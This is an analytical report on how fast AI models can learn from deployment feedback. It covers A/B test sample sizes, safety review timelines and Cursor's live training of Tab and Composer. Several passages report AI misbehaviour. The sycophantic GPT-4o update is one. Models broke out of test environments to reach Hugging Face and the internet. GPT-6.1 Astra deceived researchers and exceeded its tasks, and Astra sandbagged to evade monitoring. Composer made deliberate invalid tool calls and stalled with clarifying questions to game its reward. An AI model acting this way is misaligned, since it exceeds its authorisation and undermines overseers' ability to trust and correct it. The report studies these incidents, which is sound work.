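Even with instant feedback, a developer needs many cases to distinguish a small improvement from luck. Suppose it gives the old version to one group of users and the new version to another. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *σ*² / *δ*²,

where *σ*² is the variance of a single result and *δ* is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. It gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good.

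If users accept 25% of edits, the variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. To detect a rise of half a percentage point, the developer needs 16 × 0.1875 / 0.005² = 120,000 cases in each group, or 240,000 in total. The table compares a product that receives 400 million requests a day, roughly the volume Jain gives for Cursor's code-completion model, with an agent that produces 1,000 finished outcomes a day.

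| Rise from 25% | Cases per group | Time at 400 million a day | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 120,000 | 52 seconds | 240 days |
| 1 point | 30,000 | 13 seconds | 60 days |
| 5 points | 1,200 | Under 1 second | 2.4 days |

The times for the busy product are unrealistically short, because many requests lead to no suggestion and a careful test would run for days anyway to include both weekday and weekend users. The times for the agent are also too short, because the developer has to wait for the last outcomes. If each outcome takes 40 days to judge, the half-point test takes 280 days.

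A developer can train on far fewer cases than this, but it won't know whether a small change helped. A developer with few outcomes therefore has to look for large improvements or rely on faster signals that may be less accurate.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. In practice, results from the same user tend to be similar, since one programmer may accept almost everything and another almost nothing. If each user contributes *m* cases with a correlation of *ρ* between them, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 cases per user and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 3.45, which raises the requirement from 120,000 cases to 414,000.

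In their second study, Rahman and colleagues show how much it can matter to assume that lines of code are independent. They compared how soon people changed code by Devin and code by humans, using 22 variants of the analysis across projects. When they assumed independence, they found that people changed Devin's code sooner in 15 variants. When they allowed for similarities between lines from the same project, they found this in only 3, no more than after shuffling the labels at random.

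### What delayed feedback costs a learner

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, work out how much waiting for feedback hurts a system that makes a series of choices and learns from the results. They measure this loss as regret, the reward that the best fixed strategy would have earned minus the reward the system earned.

In the simpler case, the world is stable. There are a limited number of options, the results of each option always follow the same probabilities, and the delays don't depend on the results. Delay then adds at most a fixed amount to the expected regret:

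regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δ*ᵢ* *Gᵢ*.

Here Δ*ᵢ* is how much worse option *i* is than the best one, and *Gᵢ* is the expected maximum number of its results outstanding at once. Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of an assistant, whose edits users accept 25% and 26% of the time. If the company is never waiting for more than 1,000 results from the worse version, the delay reduces the number of accepted edits by at most 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, however long the comparison continues. Late results are as informative as early ones, so the learner can catch up when they arrive.

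In the adversarial case, results may change in any way, even in the way that hurts the learner most. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of the learner. Each copy makes a choice and then waits for its result while other copies take over. If *G* results are outstanding at most, there are *G* + 1 copies, and each learns from only a fraction of the *n* choices. If *f*(*n*) is the limit on regret without delay, the limit with delay is

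(*G* + 1) × *f*(*n* / (*G* + 1)).

For many learning methods, *f*(*n*) grows with the square root of *n*, so the formula simplifies to √(*G* + 1) × *f*(*n*). With 99 results outstanding (*G* = 99), the limit on regret is ten times as high as with no delay, and the difference grows with the number of choices.

Deployment probably falls between settings where old data stays useful and settings where it quickly goes out of date. Most users' preferences change slowly, but a new version of a programming library can make last month's feedback misleading. The wait for a label also depends on whether the code fails or works. A crash is evidence of failure as soon as it happens, but no single day without one proves that the code is correct, so the first results to arrive may make a model look worse than it is.

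Joulani and colleagues believe that the two cases really do differ, but they could prove that the higher regret is unavoidable only when the learner sees what every option would have earned. A coding assistant usually shows its users only one edit, so the proof does not apply to it, and a better method might lower the regret. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) studies delays in problems where each action affects the situations that follow, as an agent's actions do. In a slow deployment loop, a late improvement also delays the improvements that would have built on it, and regret against a fixed strategy does not measure this.

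### Records that developers may not use

Limits on permission to use data can make the wait longer. GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' data from training by default. If four fifths of an agent's 1,000 daily outcomes come from businesses, only 200 are available for training, and fewer if individuals opt out. At 200 a day, collecting 240,000 outcomes would take 1,200 days instead of 240. The excluded records are probably also the most useful for long tasks, because many projects with a measurable commercial result take place inside companies.

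A company that limits how long it stores data may delete a record before the outcome occurs. Suppose a company deletes sessions after 30 days, and changes to the code its agent wrote come after a median of 40 days, as in *Will It Survive?*. More than half of the changes would come after the company had deleted the session, so it could no longer connect them to what the model had read and done. Anthropic's limit is five years for users who agree to training, which is long enough for almost any outcome of this kind.

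A developer with permission to keep a session may still never see the result. Rahman and colleagues could follow each line of code for months because the projects were public, but most companies' code and accounts are private. Reed argues that for most kinds of work, AI companies have descriptions and advice but no record of the steps, and will have to persuade customers to share such records. Developers can avoid needing users' consent by paying annotators. Meta commissioned 27,540 example answers for Llama 2 and included no data from its own users.

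## Testing and safety review before release

Suppose the company with the date problem has trained a checkpoint on thousands of rejected edits, including the programmer's. It must now check whether the checkpoint reads dates correctly and whether the training made anything else worse. A full review consists of automated tests, red-teaming (in which experts try to make the model misbehave), evaluation by outsiders, a release decision and a staged rollout. These steps lengthen the loop only if users have to wait for them after training ends.

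### What has to wait for the final checkpoint

Much of the testing can start while the model is still in training. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red-teamers tested successive snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its release. They worked partly on unfinished versions, so many of those months may have added no time to the retraining cycle.

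| Part of the review | During training | On the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Write the tests and run them on earlier checkpoints | Run them all again |
| Red-teaming | Look for weaknesses in snapshots | Repeat the attacks that worked before and try new ones |
| Outside evaluation | Study the training methods, data and monitoring | Test the version that users will get |
| Decision | Agree on the limits the model must meet | Weigh the results, then approve or reject |
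| Staged rollout | Nothing | Try the model on a small group, then widen access |

Suppose the automated tests of the final checkpoint take two days, the red-teaming five and the outside evaluation seven. The decision then takes a day, and a trial with a small group of users takes another week. If the tests, red-teaming and outside evaluation run side by side, the review lasts 7 + 1 + 7 = 15 days. Making the automated tests twice as fast would not shorten the review, because the decision and the trial would still have to wait for the outside evaluation.

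According to the companies, the staged rollout took two days for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o and 13 days for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Outside evaluation can take much longer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, who can receive checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days apart, so it could hardly delay each release for a four-month study. The evaluators can instead examine how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, and their findings could apply to several releases.

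The decision to release a model may take only one meeting. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. A decision against release causes a significant delay, because the checkpoint then goes back into training or is never released.

### GPT-4's months and the shorter tests of 2025

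GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card, and was released on 14 March 2023. OpenAI spent the seven months in between testing the model, with help from more than 50 outside experts, and improving it in response to what they found. That period included further training as well as review.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3 before its release. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

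GPT-4's seven months cover the whole process, while o3's few days cover only some testers' access to a late version, so the two periods are not directly comparable. OpenAI had announced o3 months before releasing it, so people had been able to test earlier versions. But a tester who has a week will miss a fault that takes two months to find, unless somebody already found it in an earlier checkpoint.

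The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints rather than the version it released. OpenAI said the versions were essentially identical. Testing an earlier checkpoint saves time, and it is safe if the remaining training changes nothing important. That is hard to know in advance, because changes that each look harmless can do damage together.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

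OpenAI's update to GPT-4o combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other changes, such as a new use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The update did well in the automated tests and the small user trial. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

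| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began to restore the earlier version, which took around 24 hours |

So the faulty version was in use for about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a short exposure reached many people.

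A longer review would not necessarily have prevented this. The expert testers had already noticed something, and running the same automated tests for another month would have produced the same good scores. The trial with users had a deeper problem, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on ratings of the same kind. If people reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter will score better in both training and the trial. A developer that trains on user feedback therefore needs at least one release test that does not depend on users' approval.

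OpenAI responded by treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It began adding sycophancy tests to the review, gave hands-on testing more weight and promised to announce even subtle updates. In some cases, it also planned an extra trial with volunteers before release. The new tests can run alongside the old ones, but an extra trial delays the release for everyone else.

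### Pauses and delays in 2026

A company can plan for the routine review before every release, but a halt after an incident stops work already under way, and nobody knows in advance how long it will last. OpenAI went through both in the second half of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test | Incident |
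| July to August | OpenAI stops some training for two weeks | Halt |
| 7 August | OpenAI warns that Astra may have reached its highest level of cyber risk | Review |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run it had held back | End of halt |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the rating | Review |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | Release |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training after a model in training gets onto the internet | Halt |
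| Late September | OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | Review |
| 1 October | Training resumes | End of halt |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Release |

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then checked research projects one at a time before letting them continue. On 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended, many projects were still waiting for more secure computers.

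The review of Astra overlapped with this halt. OpenAI told the news site Axios on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, and it expanded its safety tests (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at the "critical" level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

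Existing tests were no longer enough to evaluate Astra. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but those flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also set traps based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

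Only 27 days passed between the warning and the release. OpenAI could move this quickly partly because it at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work. Software also monitors the model in use and can stop a task or prompt the user to approve an action (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Some of the checking therefore continued after release, when it no longer delayed the loop.

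GPT-6.1 Astra failed its review. According to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

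OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, but users did not get a new Astra until GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later than planned. If GPT-6.1 had learned from the programmer's complaint, that improvement would have reached users at least that much later, and later still if OpenAI did not carry it over to GPT-6.2.

The September halt had a separate cause, a research model that had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days (ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It then had its own agents attack the training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). Training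 resumed without live internet access, and the models now practise on stored copies of web pages (The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*).

Anthropic also paused some testing and training that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had reached outside systems during three security tests. It stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks, resuming them by 31 August, and briefly stopped its own tests, Reuters reported. It also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still awaited human review or better monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

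Anthropic also delayed training a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026)). Such a delay postpones the next base model, but post-training on the old one can continue.

By late November both companies were training and releasing models again under tighter rules, but GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased. Anthropic had cut its internal agent tests off from the live internet until it was confident it could control what the agents did there, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

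The two OpenAI pauses with known lengths total 25 days, about 7% of a year. If a company paused for that long every year and could do no useful work during the pauses, it would complete about 7% fewer loops. The actual loss was probably smaller for some projects, because data collection and labelling could continue, and larger for those that stayed on hold after the pauses ended.

The incidents also changed routine review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This would move part of the review into training, where it can still take time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing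 as the activity it monitors. Without additional chips, a 30-day training stage made up entirely of monitored activity would take 36 days.

### Which updates trigger a new assessment

A long review slows the deployment loop only if an update has to go through it. METR, which evaluates AI models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that they commonly set out when tests must take place. A policy written for occasional large releases is harder to apply to a model that changes every day. This difficulty appears in Anthropic's policies, in Californian and European laws, and in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with those laws.

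| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | A model updated daily |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Four times the effective compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms), or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | One series, with an assessment at least every six months |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, and a further discussion if a new model is significantly more capable | One series, unless an update is a large step |
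| OpenAI | Reason to think that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and a check every six months for the most capable models | One model, with lighter tests at some updates |
| EU Code of Practice | Largely the same conditions as OpenAI's, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the code | One model |
| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version | Depends on how the company defines a substantial change |
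| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's rule after amendments in 2026 | Probably the same as in California |

Europe's rules are the clearest. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a company does to its own model after the large first training run begins as part of the same model's life. A model that received a thousand daily updates would therefore still be the same model, and only training a new base model would create a new one. But under the Code of Practice, if a deliberate change is large enough to require a new assessment, the company must finish that assessment before it offers the changed model. Most daily updates could be released immediately, but an unusually large one would have to wait for its assessment.

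California's law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial change, but it requires each large developer to explain how it decides what counts as one. In theory, a company that updates its model daily could publish anywhere from zero to 365 reports a year, depending on how it decides. Reporting doesn't have to delay a release, because the law allows the company to publish its report on the same day.

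Small changes can add up even when none of them looks important. If each daily update improves a model's score on a dangerous skill by 0.2%, nobody would call any single update a material change, but after 180 days the score is 43% higher. A rule that compares each update with the previous day's version could miss this increase completely. Anthropic's earlier rule handled the problem well because it measured change from the last fully assessed version and also set a time limit.

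Under OpenAI's six-month check, the company does not consider a new report necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. If releases were frequent and every update counted as a more capable model, this exception would always apply to the version in use, and the protection would depend on each new version getting its own report. If all the updates counted as one model, the exception would have little effect until a successor was ready.

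Companies may also have to reassess a model whose weights have not changed. A model that has only answered questions can become riskier when someone gives it tools and lets it work unsupervised overnight. OpenAI (2026), for example, added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card on 29 September to cover dots, a new line of agents that run continuously on the same model.

### Approving updates in advance

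The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, handles software that changes after approval through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. In each plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will retrain and test the software, and the risks of those changes. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

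Suppose a program looks for fractures in X-rays from two brands of machine. The manufacturer wants to add a third brand next year, and its plan says the program must find at least 90% of fractures in 2,000 new images from that brand. If the retrained program finds 93% and passes the other checks, the manufacturer can release it. If it finds 85%, or if the manufacturer also wants it to look for tumours, the plan does not cover the change.

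The company with the coding assistant could write a similar plan. The company would retrain the assistant every day on rejected edits, give it no new tools, and require it to read both day-first and month-first files correctly. The plan would also set limits on other skills and on dangerous ones. An update that stayed within the limits could go out the same day, and any other update would get a full review.

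The tests would need careful design. Suppose each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of failing a harmless update. At least one would then fail a harmless update 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so the company would stop a good update on most days. It could reduce the overall false alarm rate to 5% by requiring stronger evidence before each test blocks an update, but it would then need nearly twice as many cases per test to detect real problems as reliably as before. It would also have to compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, or small losses would accumulate from day to day.

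A company could solve these practical problems. A more basic problem is that nobody can list everything people will use a general model for. The fracture program does one task, and doctors can say what a mistake looks like. ChatGPT's users ask for code, medical advice and comfort after a divorce. The GPT-4o update passed the tests OpenAI had written in advance, so a plan based on those tests would have approved it.

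The scheme also assumes a regulator that can refuse approval. The FDA can reject a plan or a device, but the EU code and the two state laws do not require government approval of each model before release. A company that approves its own plan could still save time, but users would have less reason to trust the limits it chose.

Advance approval is therefore a promising way to handle small updates between full reviews, but a poor substitute for reviewing a whole general model. It suits a narrow product with quick user feedback, such as code completion, better than an agent that can browse the web and run programs. Even for code completion, the plan would need to include a full review at fixed intervals to look for unforeseen problems.

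### Whether review becomes the longest stage

There are good reasons to think review takes little time. Companies can build tests during training, run many of them at once and rely on the previous model's assessment for a small update. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. With enough computers, such a test need not take much longer than its slowest task. Cursor's automated release tests let it update Composer within hours.

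The dates of GPT-6.2 Astra also suggest that review does not have to take months. If the model was one of those whose training resumed on 1 October, the rest of its training and its final review together took 47 days, even under the stricter rules. But if OpenAI had finished training it before the September halt, the review could have taken longer.

The opposite case is that review takes up a larger share of the loop as the other stages get faster. Suppose a loop takes eight weeks, two of them for review, so review is a quarter of the loop. If the company cuts everything else from six weeks to three days and still spends two weeks on review, the loop lasts 17 days and review becomes its longest stage, at 82% of the total.

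Testing and review may also get longer. OpenAI said in November that its new requirements slow its releases. It had an interest in saying so, since California sued it that month for allegedly putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. But the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that its reviews can at least delay a product.

Tests also become harder to trust as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour behind its security incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says that finding the most worrying behaviour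 before release remains difficult.

For a small update to a model that has already had a full review, the evidence favours a short wait, perhaps a few days or less. For a model that can do something new and dangerous, several weeks is more realistic, and adding computers will only partly shorten the wait. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a one-hour test might have ended before anything went wrong. One complete trial of an agent meant to work alone for a week takes at least a week, and if the trial reveals a fault, checking the repair takes another week.

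## Systems that update within hours

Systems that learn within hours make small changes to a model already in use and run only short automatic tests before each release, because a company can't update daily if every update needs a week-long trial. Cursor has described two such systems in detail: Tab, which completes code as a programmer types, and Composer, a coding agent.

### Cursor Tab

Tab's model runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. It either shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key, or shows nothing. In September 2025 Jain reported that Cursor releases new versions throughout the day and trains each one on users' reactions to the previous one. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrive at an even rate, 25 to 33 million come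 in during that time, although many lead to no suggestion.

Sometimes even a perfect model cannot predict from a file what the programmer will do next, and it should then suggest nothing. To decide when to show suggestions, GitHub Copilot used a separate filter, which the programmer Parth Thakkar examined in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained the Tab model to withhold poor suggestions.

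Jain's example rewards of 0.75 for acceptance, −0.25 for rejection and 0 for silence keep the model silent below a 25% chance of acceptance. More generally, suppose that acceptance earns *w* and rejection costs *c*. If users accept with probability *p*, a suggestion earns on average

*wp* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* > *c*/(*w* + *c*). A company that wanted a threshold of 40% could use 0.6 and 0.4. The threshold also depends on silence earning exactly zero. If silence cost 0.1 in Jain's example, the model would do better to show any suggestion with more than a 15% chance of acceptance.

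Cursor uses a policy gradient to turn these rewards into changes in the weights. The policy is the model's set of probabilities for each possible action in each situation. If π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward, the average reward *J* rises fastest when the weights move in the direction

∇*J* = E[∇ log π(*a* | *s*) × *R*(*s*, *a*)].

The E is an average over the model's own actions, and ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the change in the weights that makes an action more likely. Each accepted suggestion therefore moves the weights towards repeating it, scaled by 0.75, while each rejected suggestion moves them away from it, scaled by 0.25, and making no suggestion doesn't move them.

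Suppose the model makes a suggestion in half of the cases where it can't tell the date order, and users accept 10% of these suggestions. In 100 such cases it shows 50 suggestions, of which users accept 5 and reject 45. The total reward is 3.75 − 11.25 = −7.5, so training makes the suggestions rarer. Silence becomes more likely as a result, because the two probabilities must add up to one. If a single weight sets the probability *q* of making a suggestion, through the S-shaped logistic curve, the gradient for that weight is

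*q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − 0.25).

This is negative whenever *p* is below 25%, so repeated updates drive *q* towards zero. The model eventually stops making suggestions in these cases but can still make them elsewhere.

When *q* falls from 50% to 1%, the factor *q*(1 − *q*) in the same formula falls from 0.25 to about 0.01. If users later begin to want these suggestions, the model will learn this about 25 times more slowly than it would have at 50%, because it rarely makes one. Heavy traffic helps, since even 1% of a million cases is 10,000 suggestions.

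Cursor's published result fits this mechanism. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so it mainly interrupted users less. If users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections fall by 30%, from 70 to about 49. Jain doesn't report how many training steps this took, so the gain per loop is unknown.

*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an attempt by an outside team, RLinf, to imitate the method. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 3,000 Python examples, using one answer per request as in a live product. The model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, while a model from the same family with about 20 times as many weights scored 6.5. The team didn't have enough real users, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, graded the answers both in training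 and in the final test. A model trained on one grader's scores will tend to do well on a test scored by the same grader. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training method works with a consistent grader, but weak evidence that it works with real users.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete whole tasks. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle has four steps:

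1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Automated tests check the new checkpoint for significant regressions, and Cursor releases it if the results are good.

Moving the new weights to the computers that serve users takes very little of the five hours. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the model for Cursor, says a full copy of the weights is about a terabyte. The companies send only the differences from the previous copy, which can be about 20 times smaller. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and the model pauses for perhaps 30 seconds while the new weights load. The rest of the time must go to collecting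 data, training and testing.

The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical task requires changing 181 lines of code and comes with a 390-character description. Such tests can catch a badly broken checkpoint but not a slight decline. At a success rate of about 60%, Cursor would need around 38,000 independent attempts per version to detect a drop of one percentage point, by the rule of thumb for comparing two versions. Running the same tasks on both versions would reduce that number, but small losses could still go unnoticed from one cycle to the next.

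Cursor also ran A/B tests, giving different groups of users different versions of Composer 1.5. Edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error, and does not specify whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points. If 80% of edits had persisted before, for example, the new share would be 81.8% with a relative change or 82.3% with a change in percentage points.

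Cursor also does not present them as gains per cycle. Composer 1.5 was its newest Composer model for 38 days, enough for about 180 five-hour cycles. If the tests took place in that period, the 2.28% could have come from anywhere between one cycle and about 180. The largest improvement was in latency, which does not show that the code got better.

A five-hour training cycle can use only the reactions that arrive within it. An edit that survives for an hour counts as a success even if the programmer deletes it the following week. Cursor doesn't give a time window for its persistent-edit figure, so it's unclear whether the figure accounts for these later deletions.

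### The value and cost of fresh data

The policy gradient formula averages over the actions of the version being trained, so data from an older version can give the wrong gradient. Suppose the model with the date problem now makes suggestions in only 10% of the unclear cases, and users would still accept a tenth of them. The correct gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.15) = −0.0135. If Cursor reuses data from the earlier version, which made suggestions in half of the cases, it calculates 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.15) = −0.0675, which pushes the model towards silence five times too strongly.

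This is a simple case of a risk that Jackson and colleagues describe, in which training on old data pushes a behaviour past the point where it helps. A developer can correct for it by giving each old suggestion a weight of 0.1/0.5, or one fifth. The correction works less well for an agent, which writes thousands of tokens in one session. If the new version is 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the weight for the whole sequence is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so a few sessions could outweigh all the others.

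Short cycles largely avoid this problem because all or nearly all of the data come from the current checkpoint, but they waste some data. If collection takes two of the five hours, users spend the other three working with a checkpoint that Cursor is about to replace, so under a strict on-policy rule 60% of the day's interactions would be useless for training.

The waiting also wastes computing power. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that live training is currently quite inefficient, partly because processors sit idle for long periods. In simulated training, one group of computers attempts tasks while another adjusts the weights, so both stay busy. The data are then slightly out of date because they come from older weights, and Cursor limits the mismatch by loading new weights while an attempt is still running.

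Simulation also lets the model attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times. If two of 16 attempts succeed, training can reward whatever set those two apart. A live session provides just one attempt, and if it fails, the developer cannot easily tell whether the model made a mistake or the task was too hard. Failed attempts in simulation also waste only computing time and don't frustrate users.

Cursor uses live training because simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer. Cassano adds that the model sometimes detects that an environment is simulated and behaves differently there.

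### Two reward failures

Composer found two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model received no penalty for it. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

The arithmetic resembles Tab's. If success earned 1 and failure −1, an honest attempt with a chance *p* of success would earn 2*p* − 1 on average, which is negative when *p* is below one half. Examples with broken calls were discarded and contributed nothing to training, so on a hard task a broken call was better than an honest attempt. Composer's designers had accidentally given the model a way to earn zero, which Tab's designers had done deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call then earns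 −1 in this example, so an honest attempt earns at least as much, however hard the task.

In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, but it has not published the new formula.

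This fault is harder to repair because some questions are useful. If nothing in a project shows whether dates put the day or the month first, a good assistant should ask. Penalizing every question would teach the model to guess, but without any penalty it could ask questions to avoid work. The reward has to depend on whether the request was unclear, which is difficult to judge.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are a bigger risk in live training, since the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores its data. But they argue that users make the failures harder to hide, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while people with work to finish will complain. This argument is convincing for an assistant that stops editing code, but weaker for faults that users enjoy, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update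 to GPT-4o.

With frequent updates, a flawed reward can also affect more releases. If a new checkpoint ships every five hours, a fault that goes unnoticed for a week could affect 33 of them. Models also learn to exploit flawed rewards in simulated training, but the developer has time to find the problem before release. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an exercise in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. It found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like.

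### Five-hour updates and named versions

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Cursor also released four named versions of Composer. The scores below are percentages on CursorBench.

| Version | Release | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 29 October 2025 | First version | 38.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 9 February 2026 | 20 times as much reinforcement learning on the same base model | 44.2 |
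| Composer 2 | 19 March 2026 | New base model, further training on code and large-scale simulated tasks | 61.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 18 May 2026 | Same base as Composer 2, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks and written feedback on specific mistakes | 63.2 |

The first three scores come from the same edition of the test. The last comes from *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. It may belong to a later edition, so the 1.9-point rise between the last two versions is uncertain.

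Composer 1.5 improved without a new base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning, which used more computing power than the base model's original training.

Composer 2 made the largest jump, 17.1 points, and was built on a new base model, Kimi K2.5. But Kimi K2.5 on its own scored only 36.0, less than Composer 1.5, so most of the improvement depended on what Cursor did with it. Cursor first trained the model further on a large collection of code, then applied reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. A Cursor executive put the base model's share of the total computing at about a quarter (The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026)), so Cursor's training used roughly three times as much computing as Moonshot's training of the base model.

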